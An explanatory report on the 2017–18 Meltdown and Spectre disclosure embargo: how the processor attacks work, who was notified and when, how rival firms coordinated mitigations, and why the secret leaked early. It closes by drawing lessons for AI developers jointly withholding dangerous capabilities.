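# Multi-vendor embargoes on hardware vulnerabilities: Spectre, Meltdown and what they show about joint restraint on dangerous AI capabilities

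## What is a hardware vulnerability embargo, and why did Meltdown and Spectre need one?

A hardware vulnerability embargo is an agreement among companies to keep a flaw in computer chips secret until a set date, so that they can prepare fixes before attackers learn of it. The best-known one covered Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that let a program read memory it should not be able to access. In June 2017 Google researchers reported the underlying flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm, whose processor designs are used in most of the world's computers and phones. Over the following months a growing number of firms, many of them direct competitors, worked on fixes and kept the flaws secret. The flaws became public on 3 January 2018, about seven months after the first report and six days before the agreed date.

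### Disclosure, secrecy and embargoes

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or a service that someone can exploit (*Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, 2020). Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told a US Senate committee that the supply of vulnerabilities was effectively unlimited (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988.

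Whoever finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell. The finder may do nothing, which CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) considers perfectly reasonable in many situations. The finder may also tell the maker and its known customers but never the public. This spares the firm bad press, but CERT/CC considers it impractical for most widely used or open-source software, where nobody can reach every user. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, which warns users and puts pressure on a slow maker but also informs attackers before anyone has a defence. Limited disclosure gives users enough information to protect themselves and withholds the technical detail that would help someone build an attack.

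Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the compromise that Manion described as current best practice. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishes once a fix is ready or a deadline passes. Without a deadline, the flaw can end up staying secret permanently. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, normally publishes 90 days after it tells a vendor. The embargo is the period of secrecy between the private report and publication. It depends on no attacker finding the same flaw in the meantime and on nobody who knows about it talking.

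Both hopes weaken as the number of participants grows. Manion called bilateral disclosure, between one researcher and one vendor, "largely a solved problem", but he considered multi-party disclosure, in which several organisations must each change their products, unsolved. Its participants work at different speeds and answer to different customers. Official advice has since become warier of long embargoes. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw for themselves. They also warn that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

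CVD also assumes that an identifiable party can fix the problem. CERT/CC once handled a weakness shared by every classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard machine learning method, and had no obvious vendor to notify. Meltdown and Spectre were difficult for the opposite reason, because they involved too many vendors.

### How the attacks work

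A processor computes far faster than main memory can deliver data. When a program's next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived yet, the wait can last several hundred clock cycles, as Kocher, Genkin and colleagues explain in *Spectre Attacks* (2018). Processors use this time for speculative execution. They save a checkpoint, predict which path the program will take and run ahead along it. If the prediction is right, the processor keeps the work and has saved time; otherwise, it discards the work and returns to the checkpoint. Chip designers long assumed that the discarded work was harmless because none of its results reached the program, although researchers had discussed the danger as early as 1995, according to Manion.

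The assumption failed because of the cache, a small, fast store inside the processor that holds copies of recently used data. Going back to the checkpoint does not clear the cache, so whatever the discarded instructions fetched is still there. A program can detect it by timing how long data takes to arrive, because cached data arrives faster than data from main memory.

Suppose the discarded instructions read a secret number between 0 and 255 and used it to choose which of 256 items to fetch. The processor erases the number. The attacker then times a read of each item, finds that only item 84 comes back fast, and knows that the secret was 84. Security researchers call a measurable by-product that reveals secrets a side channel. Meltdown and Spectre both rely on this one, but they differ in how they get the processor to access the secret.

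Meltdown breaks the isolation between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's address space, the range of addresses the program can refer to, and relied on the processor to block access. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) gives speed as the reason, since the machine could then switch between programs without reloading its map of the kernel. The kernel usually holds a map of all physical memory, so a program that could read the kernel's memory could read nearly everything in the machine's memory.

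Vulnerable processors fetched forbidden data and began computing with it before acting on the permission check. They then cancelled that work, but its trace in the cache remained. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, describe the flaw as a kind of race between the fetch and the check. They read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with an error rate as low as 0.02%, and recovered passwords stored in the Firefox browser. The attack needed no special privileges or software bug, so it worked on both Linux and Windows.

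Spectre makes the victim program leak its own memory, without bypassing that permission check. Horn (2018), the Project Zero researcher who found the flaws independently of the academic teams, labelled Spectre's two original versions variants 1 and 2, and Meltdown variant 3.

Variant 1, "bounds check bypass", exploits the test a program uses to check that a request falls within permitted limits. The attacker sends acceptable requests until the processor predicts that the test will pass, then sends an unacceptable one. Before the test finishes, the processor proceeds as though it had passed and reads data beyond the limits. Variant 2, "branch target injection", exploits the processor's record of where earlier jumps in a program led. The attacker fills that record with misleading entries, so that the victim program speculatively executes instructions that expose its data.

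Variant 2 was the most alarming variant for cloud companies. Horn used a virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents, to read kernel memory on the physical machine hosting it. The attack read only about 1,500 bytes per second, after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a large machine. That is slow compared with Meltdown, and an attacker has to tailor Spectre to each victim, but an encryption key fits easily within a few thousand bytes.

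Meltdown and Spectre did not affect all chipmakers equally. Lipp and colleagues found Meltdown on Intel designs going back to at least 2010 but could not reproduce it on AMD or Arm chips. They were cautious about that negative result because a simpler demonstration of the same effect worked on both, and some Arm-based chips did turn out to be vulnerable. Kocher and colleagues confirmed Spectre on several generations of Intel processors, AMD's Ryzen line, and Arm-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. AMD therefore had to prepare for Spectre, but there was a real chance it could tell customers that Meltdown, the worse attack, was Intel's problem.

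### Why no single firm could fix them

The flaws were in processors already used in billions of devices, and nobody was going to recall them. That left mitigation, a change that blocks or weakens an attack without removing the underlying flaw. Mitigations were needed in at least six places, which different firms controlled.

Microcode is low-level code inside a processor that the maker can update after sale. Only Intel could write it for Intel chips, and only AMD for AMD's. For Spectre variant 2, microcode updates added instructions to limit how the processor predicts jumps, which other firms' software then had to call. The chipmakers could not simply send these updates to users. According to Microsoft's *Understanding the performance impact of Spectre and Meltdown mitigations on Windows Systems*, a post of 9 January 2018, the chipmaker gives microcode to the PC manufacturer, which decides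 whether to release it to customers.

Intel could not ship the fix for Meltdown by itself, because the attack had to be stopped in the operating system, and Microsoft, Apple and the Linux developers each controlled their own. They had to remove the kernel's memory from every program's address space. In 2017 academic researchers had published a Linux patch called KAISER that did this to defend against a less serious attack, which revealed the kernel's location in memory. Lipp and colleagues found that KAISER also happened to block Meltdown. The version that Linux adopted is called kernel page-table isolation (KPTI). The work was broad even for a single company. Microsoft supported 45 editions of Windows and had released patches for 41 of them by 9 January.

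Hypervisors, the programs that divide one physical computer into several virtual ones, needed their own updates. Microsoft controls Hyper-V, while open-source projects maintain KVM and Xen. A business running Hyper-V on its own servers had to install both Microsoft's update and the new microcode before it could rely on the separation between its virtual machines.

Some of the protection had to go into the programs themselves, which involved compilers, the tools that translate source code into machine instructions. Google engineers devised the "retpoline", a substitute for the vulnerable kind of jump that avoids the processor's predictor. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2018) points out that all the affected software has to be recompiled, which may be impossible for old programs or programs whose source code the user does not have. Microsoft also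 changed its compiler to protect against variant 1 and sent out recompiled parts of Windows. Each software publisher had to recompile its own programs to gain these protections.

Browsers routinely run code from websites the user has no reason to trust. Kocher and colleagues wrote a program in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read data from the memory of the browser running it. Microsoft added protections to Edge and Internet Explorer. Google scheduled its protections for Chrome 64, due on 23 January 2018, as 9to5Google reported, and in the meantime offered an optional setting that kept websites in separate address spaces. The Chrome release was due two weeks after the planned end of the embargo, which ended early.

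The cloud hosts, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had the most at stake because they run different customers' programs on the same machines. They were also the best placed to act, since one company could protect many customers at once. Microsoft had updated every server in Azure, its cloud service, by 9 January. Customers who ran untrusted code inside a rented machine still had to install patches themselves.

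Manion distinguishes horizontal supply chains, in which many vendors must each change their own products, from vertical ones, in which one vendor originates a fix and others have to pass it down. Meltdown and Spectre involved both kinds. Intel, AMD and the firms using Arm designs each had to fix their own chips, and Microsoft, Apple and the Linux developers each had to fix their own kernels. Intel's microcode updates also had to go through a manufacturer such as Dell or Lenovo before they reached users.

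Because of this structure, the firms needed a common disclosure date as well as private notice. FIRST warns vendors that a published fix can reveal the same vulnerability in other companies' products. If one operating-system maker had released and explained its fix in the autumn of 2017, a capable attacker could have used it to work out how to attack machines that other vendors had not yet fixed. Vendors that finished early therefore had to wait for the rest. Manion thought some unfairness was nearly inevitable, because a coordinator will either miss a downstream vendor or keep a prepared one waiting.

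The firms were also waiting for fixes that would not fully solve the problem. Kocher and colleagues advised readers to treat any software or microcode countermeasure as a stopgap, and Manion told the Senate that fixing most of the vulnerabilities would require newly designed hardware.

### What the early mitigations cost

Speculative execution and the old practice of keeping the kernel in every program's address space both make computers faster, so restricting them was bound to slow machines down. With page-table isolation, the processor has to switch memory maps every time a program calls the kernel and again when the kernel returns control, so programs that call the kernel constantly slow down the most.

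The trade publication Dark Reading (2018) reported early expert forecasts that the mitigations would slow Linux and Windows by up to 30%. Microsoft found single-digit percentage slowdowns on Windows 10 PCs from 2016 or later, too small for most people to notice. It expected some users of older Windows 10 PCs and most users of older Windows 7 or 8 PCs to notice a difference. Servers slowed down more, especially those that read and write a lot of data. Microsoft attributed most of the slowdown to the variant 2 mitigations and said those for the other two variants had minimal effect.

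In 2018, Prout and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory measured how the Meltdown and Spectre fixes affected performance on the laboratory's own supercomputer. They compared an unprotected Linux system with one that had page-table isolation, retpolines and new microcode all enabled.

| Task | Slowdown with all three mitigations |
|---|---|
| Opening 1,000 network connections | about 15% |
| The same, behind the laboratory's firewall | about 21% |
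| Writing a file to a local disk, one byte at a time | about 50% |
| The same, on a shared network file system | about 33% |
| Processing an image in parallel Matlab | 21% |
| Training a small neural network in TensorFlow | 16% |

The network and disk tests were deliberate worst cases, since hardly any well-written program saves a file byte by byte. The last two rows are harder to dismiss because they describe ordinary scientific work. The team expected little effect on those programs, which seldom call on the kernel, but they did slow down, and the team traced nearly all of the loss to the microcode. With every software mitigation switched off, the new microcode alone still reduced performance by 19% and 15%. An operator with an isolated machine and trusted users might reasonably have declined the protection, but could not easily avoid the slowdown if some other repair required the same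 firmware update. All these figures are from 2018 and the first generation of patches, and Prout's come from one model of Intel server chip that was already some years old, so they don't show how much performance a computer loses today.

Slowdowns this large were hard to hide. Linux developers work in public, so outsiders could see a patch that slowed every request to the kernel and had reason to ask what it was for. Chipmakers sell their products largely on speed, so they had a commercial interest in how and when the news broke.

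### Why the case bears on AI

AI developers may face a similar choice. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model may want to hold it back, but doubt that this would help if a rival releases the same thing a month later. In 2017, companies that compete fiercely for the same customers agreed to hold back hazardous information, and most of them did so for months. Any one of them could have ended the arrangement alone, and CISA notes that this is true of embargoes in general, since any party that knows of a vulnerability can disclose it. Microsoft had learned of the flaws under a non-disclosure agreement, so talking would have had legal consequences, but the agreement could not have made the information secret again once it was published. Theorists call a related hazard the unilateralist's curse. When each of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic or mistaken of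 them tends to decide for all. The comparison with AI is limited because the chip firms were waiting for repairs and had an end date, whereas developers holding back a dangerous capability may have neither.

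## Who was told about the flaws, when, and by whom?

On 1 June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero emailed Intel, AMD and Arm to report that their processors could leak secrets through speculative execution. He had discovered this in April, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2018). The email included a working attack on Intel and AMD chips. Horn left each firm to work out how exposed it was and which other companies needed to know. He also asked the firms not to "share information unnecessarily", as quoted in The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018).

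Horn added that he had told nobody else at Google. Project Zero reports a flaw only to the maker of the faulty product, partly so that nobody can accuse it of giving its parent company early warning. The chipmakers overlooked Horn's statement and began notifying companies such as Microsoft, but assumed that Google already knew because one of its researchers had found the flaws. Google's incident response team heard in mid-July, 45 days after the email. Matt Linton, a member of that team, gave this account at the Black Hat security conference, according to SearchSecurity's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018).

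By then, half of Project Zero's usual 90-day disclosure period had passed. Paul Turner, a Google engineer, said in the Google Cloud Platform Podcast episode *CPU Vulnerability Security with Matt Linton and Paul Turner* that Google started work on mitigations at the same time as other companies and did not seek a head start. By Linton's dates, however, Google started after Microsoft.

### The order of notification

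In February 2018 the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) wrote to the companies that it was "far from clear" who had known about the flaws and when. Participants' own accounts, some from later that year, establish much of the sequence. Intel (2018) explained its part in a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Kim (2018), Arm's chief marketing officer, gave Arm's dates to the Senate in *Testimony of Joyce Kim*. For the open-source projects, the best account is Edge's (2018) *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*, a report on a panel of developers held three weeks after the flaws became public. Staff from Google, Microsoft and Red Hat gave their accounts at Black Hat, in a session covered by SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018). The date when computer makers were told comes from a confidential Intel document, reported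 in SearchSecurity's *Intel Spectre vulnerability memo raises questions of OEM disclosures*.

| Date (2017) | Who learned | From whom | What they learned, and on what terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Intel, AMD, Arm | Horn | The flaw and a working attack, with a request to limit sharing | The Verge |
| Soon after 1 June | Microsoft | Intel | The flaws, under a non-disclosure agreement | Taipei Times for the date, Microsoft for the terms |
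| By about 11 June | Arm's "architecture partners", which design their own chips | Arm | Enough to test their own designs | Kim |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team | Not stated | The flaws, 45 days after the first report | SearchSecurity |
| Late October | Companies already under the embargo | Microsoft | That the attack also worked in web browsers | SearchSecurity |
| Around late October | Linux kernel maintainers | People already informed, including a Google engineer | The flaws, after an approval process inside Google | Edge |
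| 29 November | Computer makers | Intel | At least Spectre variant 2, under a non-disclosure agreement | SearchSecurity |
| End of November | Red Hat, a Linux distributor | Not stated | Official notice of the flaws | SearchSecurity |
| About 13 December | Researchers in Graz and at Cyberus, who had found Meltdown themselves | Intel | That others had reported it first, and that it was to stay secret until January | Taipei Times |
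| About 24 December | The BSD projects, which make free operating systems | Not stated | The flaws | Edge |

Several of these dates are uncertain. Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* states that parts of all seven companies questioned by the House (Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google) had known since June. This is true of Google only because Project Zero belongs to it. Amazon's date is vaguer. Marty Puranik, who runs the smaller cloud host Atlantic.net, told All About Circuits that he believed Amazon had known since about June, but he was not a party to the embargo. The first email may also have covered only Spectre. The Verge describes it as a report of what became Spectre, while Kim dates Arm's knowledge of both Spectre and Meltdown to 1 June.

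It is also unclear when Linux kernel developers were told. Kees Cook, who works on kernel security at Google, told the panel Edge covered that he had tried to get the kernel maintainers informed around their summit in late October, nearly five months after Horn's email, especially those responsible for Intel and AMD processors. Jonathan Corbet, who chaired the panel, said roughly three months passed before kernel developers became involved. Both may be right, because programmers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft were already working on KAISER, the patch that became page-table isolation, around the end of summer. Some people writing kernel code therefore probably knew before the maintainers did. Cook said that work on the kernel sped up once the maintainers knew.

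Press accounts also differ on which flaws Intel's memo to computer makers covered. The Register's *Intel alerted computer makers to chip flaws on Nov 29* says the memo described both Meltdown and Spectre. SearchSecurity, which viewed the document, says it concerned Spectre variant 2. SearchSecurity's account is plausible, because computer makers had to pass on the microcode for variant 2 but did not need to know about Meltdown to do so. Intel released the first batch of microcode to outside companies on 24 December, 16 days before the planned announcement.

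The only date for the BSD projects comes from Benno Rice, a FreeBSD core team member, who said they heard roughly eleven days before the flaws became public. That means 23 or 24 December, depending on the time zone. Even if the embargo had run to its planned end, they would have had little more than two weeks, over Christmas, for work that Microsoft had been doing since the summer. Rice did not put the delay down to "malice or nastiness". One possible explanation is that coordinators sometimes hold back notice from a vendor whose disclosure policy doesn't fit a long embargo, as Manion told the Senate. He thought this might have happened with Meltdown and Spectre but named no vendor.

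Many organisations heard later still. Puranik thought most smaller cloud hosts found out just after Christmas, and Katie McLaughlin of Divio, another small provider, said her company learned only when the news broke. Governments and CERT/CC received no official notice before publication.

### Who set the date and who chose the recipients

Project Zero controlled the disclosure date. Its standard 90-day deadline would have expired on 30 August 2017. According to SearchSecurity, Project Zero's public issue tracker records a "deadline grace" on 7 August but gives no complete timeline. Intel told the House that Project Zero eventually extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies that were developing mitigations. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* summarises similar accounts from other companies' letters. None of these accounts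 shows when the parties settled on 9 January, but Intel was using that date by 29 November.

The new date, 9 January, fell 222 days after Horn's email, about two and a half times the normal 90-day period. Turner said the companies could not have deployed all the necessary mitigations along the supply chain within 90 days. There were more ordinary reasons for choosing 9 January itself. It was the day of Microsoft's regular monthly security update, as The Verge points out, and it fell during the Consumer Electronics Show, a big trade fair that might have drawn attention away from the bad news.

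Google's Project Zero would normally publish a flaw after 90 days even if the vendor ignored the deadline, so any delay required its agreement. The rival chipmakers therefore never had to negotiate an embargo among themselves from nothing. They started with a 90-day deadline and persuaded Project Zero to extend it. Google understated Project Zero's power in its letter to the House. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*, the letter presented Project Zero as a neutral finder of flaws whose 90-day policy other companies could follow or not.

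The chipmakers decided which other companies to tell. Linton said at Black Hat that they "owned the embargo" and that the usual rules of disclosure left this decision to them. They used this freedom in quite different ways.

Arm divided its customers by what they could do with the information. Its architecture partners license Arm's basic specification and design their own processors, so only they could tell whether those processors were vulnerable. Arm told them within ten days. Its implementation partners manufacture processors that Arm has fully designed, and Arm already knew which of those were affected and was preparing the mitigations itself. It told them in January 2018, about seven months after hearing from Horn. Kim defended this sequence by saying that these customers had no mitigations of their own to develop. When a fourth variant emerged later in 2018, however, Arm gave affected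 implementation partners about a month's notice.

Intel first had a core group develop the mitigations. It then told certain customers, including computer makers and cloud providers, only as much as they needed to install and test them. Intel argued in its letter that telling more companies would not have produced the fixes any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. AMD was the most restrictive of the three. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of AMD's letter, the company accepted Google's deadlines and told no other parties.

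A company's chance of hearing early therefore depended on which chipmaker it dealt with and whether someone who already knew spoke up for it. Linton said the chipmakers mostly chose the right parties, but he still had to press them to include more. He looked for companies that maintained an operating system or virtualisation software, designed chips, or wrote low-level code that interacted with speculative execution. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat preferred the simpler rule of including anyone who could add value. He said he had to be "very vocal" to get other commercial Linux companies included, although they then helped to develop the fixes. Even inside Google, Cook had to get colleagues through an approval process he called "somewhat difficult" before he could discuss the flaws with them.

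The obligation to keep quiet took different forms. Horn had made a request of the chipmakers, backed by his team's reputation and its ability to publish. Intel's customers signed confidentiality agreements that ran until 9 January, which made Project Zero's date contractual. Intel marked its 11-page memo to computer makers as confidential and told recipients to encrypt sensitive details when asking technical questions or proposing "coordination with other parties". So a computer maker that wanted to discuss the flaws with another was supposed to raise it with Intel first. Some of these restrictions seem to have continued after the flaws became public. Three weeks after publication, Corbet said that people at the conference in Sydney were still not allowed to say the names of the vulnerabilities.

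No one in these accounts describes a vote, or a standing body with authority over the date or the list of recipients. Manion called the process "vendor-led". Linton described an "ad hoc group" of affected companies that believed they could contribute, kept small enough to contain the secret. Existing institutions might have taken on the job. Intel belonged to an industry consortium on internet security. Intel's letter also cited CERT/CC's guide to disclosure as one of the standards the company had followed, but CERT/CC had no part in the coordination. The Linux community had its own procedure for embargoed flaws, which Corbet thought worked reasonably well. Cook replied that it was designed for software bugs, and that hardware flaws had been too rare for anyone to build an equivalent. Rice doubted that such embargoes could be consistent without some coordinating body.

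Still, the order of notification roughly resembles the one Manion recommends, which starts with the firms whose original product contains the flaw, continues with the makers of operating systems and virtualisation software, and adds major service providers when a case is serious enough. The chipmakers were told before Microsoft, in keeping with that order. But the Linux maintainers were not told until October, and the BSD projects not until Christmas, even though their position in the supply chain was much the same as Microsoft's.

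### From separate channels to a shared meeting

For the first five months, the companies hardly worked together. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, described the early arrangement as "hub-and-spoke". Each software company dealt with the chipmakers at the centre and had little or no contact with the other software companies. The chipmakers didn't talk much to each other either. Robinson said at Black Hat that they "don't like to share information".

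This kept the number of conversations down, which helps secrecy, but it also meant that one company could know something important without the others knowing. The clearest example is browsers, which the joint effort did not cover until late October, when Microsoft told the other companies that it had built a working browser attack. This meant that far more people were at risk, and only about ten weeks remained before the planned announcement. The late start may explain why Google's protections for Chrome were not due until two weeks after the planned announcement.

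After several months of separate work, the companies concluded that they would not solve the problem quickly unless they combined their efforts, according to SC Magazine's (2018) account of the same Black Hat session. Linton said the next step was a summit. Because the companies were competitors, their lawyers first had to draw up an agreement to ensure that nobody disclosed proprietary information, and the participants had to get past their distrust of one another. In early November, representatives of the chipmakers, the research teams and a small number of other companies, including Google and Microsoft, met in person.

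Google's Turner explained retpoline, his defence against Spectre variant 2, to Microsoft and the other vendors. "Who shares mitigations with competitors?" Doerr asked the Black Hat audience, adding that Google and Microsoft "don't always get along". Google had strong commercial grounds for keeping the method to itself, since it competed with Microsoft and Amazon for cloud customers. Google's *More details about mitigations for the CPU Speculative Execution issue* (2018) said that retpoline had a negligible effect on the speed of the company's own systems. A rival without it might have had to accept a slower defence.

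Doerr called the meeting a turning point, after which collaboration rose by "an order of magnitude". Linton agreed that until then "we were all afraid to talk to one another". Both men were describing their own work on a shared stage, so some of their praise may be courtesy. But they had little reason to invent the preceding five months of poor communication, which reflects badly on everyone involved. Cook's remark that the kernel work accelerated after the maintainers joined in late October also suggests a real change at about this time.

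Red Hat, whose Linux system runs on many business servers, was not officially notified until weeks after the meeting, although SC Magazine describes the meeting's purpose as gathering all the stakeholders. Robinson said that the earlier collaboration helped his team but that they still had substantial work to do. Red Hat had about six weeks before the planned date, while Microsoft had already had most of the summer and autumn.

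### The researchers who found the flaws again

While the companies worked in secret, outside researchers found the same flaws. Horn names ten people who also reported them before publication, including academics at Graz University of Technology in Austria, two staff members of the German security firm Cyberus Technology, and a group around Paul Kocher, an independent researcher.

Much of this work started with Anders Fogh, a malware researcher in Germany. In 2016 he discussed possible attacks on processors with Daniel Gruss and Michael Schwarz of the Graz team, who thought Intel would surely have caught anything so serious. In early 2017 Fogh realized that speculative execution might make such an attack possible. On 28 July, eight weeks after Horn's private email, he published a blog post describing his failed attempt at a Meltdown-style attack. The failure strengthened other researchers'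 doubts.

The Graz team took the idea more seriously in the autumn, partly because of the embargo itself. The team had published KAISER as a defence against a fairly minor weakness, but engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft were now pushing hard to get it into Linux, sometimes without saying why. According to Gruss, Amazon wanted every Linux user to have one patch even though it had found that the patch made certain operations take about 400% longer. The researchers inferred that the companies were hiding a much larger problem. They tested the attack on Sunday 3 December, and it worked.

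Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer at Cyberus, reached the same result by a different route. In late November he spent part of an evening in Dresden puzzling over Fogh's post with friends, then went home and had working code by two in the morning. He and his colleague Werner Haas told Intel at about the same time as the Graz team did.

Kocher left a full-time job at the chip company Rambus in 2017 and began studying how processor designers trade security for speed, which led him to Spectre. Accounts of when his group reported it are vague. Linton said only that another team made the discovery "a few months later", and he seems to have treated all the outside researchers as one team. He said the name Spectre covers both variants 1 and 2 because the researchers who chose it had not worked out everything that separates the two. They therefore thought they had two bugs, while Project Zero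 counted three.

The finders did not know of Horn's report, but their discoveries were not statistically independent. Prescher was following up Fogh's post, and the Graz team had been talking to Fogh for more than a year and could also see the embargoed companies working on the patch the team had written. In cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), Fogh compares processor research to mapping unknown territory. Nearly everyone starts from the same published papers, so they see similar gaps and follow the same paths. The case is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often outsiders rediscover flaws in general, but it suggests that a secret in an active research field is less safe than the number of people who know it would imply.

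The Graz team heard nothing from Intel for more than a week, which surprised Schwarz. The reply came on 13 December according to Bloomberg, or on 12 December if, as The Verge reports, the team wrote on 3 December and waited nine days. Intel said that it already knew of the problem from Horn and others, that the matter was secret, and that publication would follow in early January. The Graz researchers had expected the usual 90 days to start with their own report, but they were joining an embargo that had been running for over six months and had less than four weeks left.

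Intel was at first reluctant to let the two teams contribute. After they pressed, it put them in touch with the other researchers, and everyone began coordinating the release of patches. A group of ten researchers spoke over Skype every two days and worked through Christmas. Neither the Bloomberg report nor The Verge mentions a signed agreement with the Graz team, which seems to have kept the secret because it accepted the custom of private reporting. In early December, more than a month before the agreed date, either team could have published a working attack on the processors in most of the world's PCs, and Intel could hardly have stopped it.

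## Why did the secret come out six days early?

The secret came out early because Linux developers wrote their Meltdown fix in public. Outsiders noticed that the fix's stated purpose didn't justify its urgency or the loss of performance, and an AMD engineer's email then pointed them towards the cause. On 3 January 2018 a researcher outside the embargo produced a working attack, and Google ended the secrecy that afternoon. Neither the Graz team nor Cyberus published early, and no account of the embargo describes an insider passing the secret to the press.

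### A repair with a cover story

The patch that became page-table isolation predates the embargo. Gruss (2017) proposed it to Linux developers on 4 May 2017, in *KAISER - do not map kernel in user mode*, to fix kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR). KASLR puts the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory so that an attacker who has found some other bug does not know where to attack, but researchers had published several ways of finding the kernel. Horn (2017) replied on the public mailing list the next day, when he had already found the processor flaws but had not yet told the chipmakers. The patch could not have revealed Meltdown at that stage, because the Graz team did not know about it when they wrote the code.

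Dave Hansen, an Intel engineer, almost certainly knew of Meltdown when he posted a heavily reworked version on 31 October (Hansen, 2017, *KAISER: unmap most of the kernel from userspace page tables*). Corbet (2018), in *A page-table isolation update*, reports a session at which Hansen recalled realising that KAISER would deal with Meltdown. One of the first things he then did was speed up the code with a feature of recent Intel chips, and the October patches already contained that speed-up. Hansen did not mention Meltdown in his post. He gave the same reason as Gruss, that the patches made KASLR harder to defeat. This was true, but it left out the main reason for the work.

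Its weak point was KAISER's effect on performance. The Graz team had put the slowdown at 0.28%. Hansen rejected that figure and gave 5% as typical, with a worst case of roughly 30% on a networking test. Another test repeated one quick request to the kernel, and the rate fell from 5.2 million requests per second to 3 million, or to 2.2 million on chips without the feature that reduces the slowdown. Anyone who read these figures could ask why Intel wanted Linux users to accept such a large slowdown to strengthen KASLR, which only hinders attackers who have another bug to exploit.

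On 4 December, Thomas Gleixner, a senior kernel developer, posted the work, now 60 patches, under its new name in *Kernel Page Table Isolation (was KAISER)* (Gleixner, 2017). He copied in Gruss, whose team had got Meltdown working the day before.

Companies with closed software left less obvious clues. Microsoft sent an early patch to volunteer Windows testers in November, and on 14 December Amazon warned its cloud customers to expect reboots on 5 January. Both gave vague reasons, according to The Verge. Anyone who compared these actions with the Linux work could guess that the problem lay beneath any one operating system and that a date in early January mattered.

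### What the December merge gave away

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on its kernel, normally accepts new features only during a short period at the start of each release cycle. He then issues release candidates, test versions that should receive only important fixes. On 18 December, just after the fourth candidate for version 4.15, he merged the groundwork for page-table isolation. He gave KASLR leaks and sturdier code as the reasons, in a note quoted by The Verge.

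Two days later, in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation*, Corbet (2017) explained why this looked odd. Corbet edits LWN, a news site that kernel developers read closely. He would normally have expected years of debate over such a deep change, especially one that slowed machines down, but this one was moving quickly, and many core kernel developers had evidently spent a lot of time on it. The patches had reached version 163, and the developers had not posted most of those versions publicly. Torvalds expected the change to reach older kernels already in use, and similar patches for Arm chips were on their way. Corbet concluded that the work had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline".

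By 20 December, any reader of LWN could infer that a serious flaw existed, that someone had set a deadline, and that the flaw probably affected more than Intel's processors. The article did not explain how the flaw worked, and Corbet still described the patches as a defence of KASLR.

Torvalds's approval also made outsiders suspicious, since he was known for blocking patches that reduced performance. Edge's report of the January panel quotes Cook, the Google kernel developer, summing up their reaction as "Wow, Linus is happy with this, something is terribly wrong". The work then moved faster than even Corbet had predicted. He had expected the main patches to wait for the next release cycle, about a month away, but *Kernel page-table isolation merged* (Corbet, 2017) reported on 30 December that Torvalds had merged them too.

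### The AMD email

Linux now protected all x86 processors by default, including both Intel's and AMD's. A comment in the code read "Assume for now that ALL x86 CPUs are insecure". The protection would have slowed AMD customers' machines to guard against a flaw that AMD believed its chips did not have.

Late on 26 December, AMD's Tom Lendacky (2017) sent the public kernel list a small patch, *Do not enable PTI on AMD processors*, that exempted his company's chips from page-table isolation (PTI). He wrote that AMD processors were not subject to the attacks that PTI blocks. Their design does not let a program make references, "including speculative references", to more privileged data when the attempt would cause a page fault, the processor's signal that it has refused an access.

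If AMD's chips were safe because they refused such references even during speculation, readers could infer that the chips that needed the patch probably allowed them. That pointed to the late permission check that Meltdown exploits. Chris Williams, US bureau chief of the technology news site The Register, told The Verge that nobody had mentioned speculative memory references until then, and called the mention "the trigger".

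AMD may not have broken the embargo on purpose. It had a clear commercial reason to send the patch, and kernel developers are supposed to justify their changes, so some of what looks indiscreet was routine. Hansen's (2017) reply, about three hours later, shows that the exemption needed defending. He asked whether users could still switch the protection on, and he did not want the code to imply that one vendor "has never and will never be affected".

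But Lendacky wrote more than he needed to. His patch replaced two lines of code, and the first sentence of his explanation would have justified it. His remark about speculation reassured readers about AMD's design, but it also revealed the mechanism. AMD could perhaps also have waited until after 9 January to send the patch. On 30 December Corbet guessed that version 4.15 would need at least an eighth release candidate, and candidates normally appear weekly, so the patch might still have made the final version. The risk in waiting was that updates to older kernels would bring the fix to AMD machines before AMD had its exemption.

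Lendacky probably wrote the email to defend AMD's commercial interests and revealed too much by accident. A company that wanted to expose the flaw had more direct ways to do so, and Lendacky neither named the flaw nor mentioned Intel. AMD benefited when the first headlines blamed Intel alone, but that is weak evidence that it planned the disclosure. The kernel maintainers accepted the patch on 3 January, about seven hours before the embargo ended, and Lendacky's (2018) explanation entered the permanent record with it.

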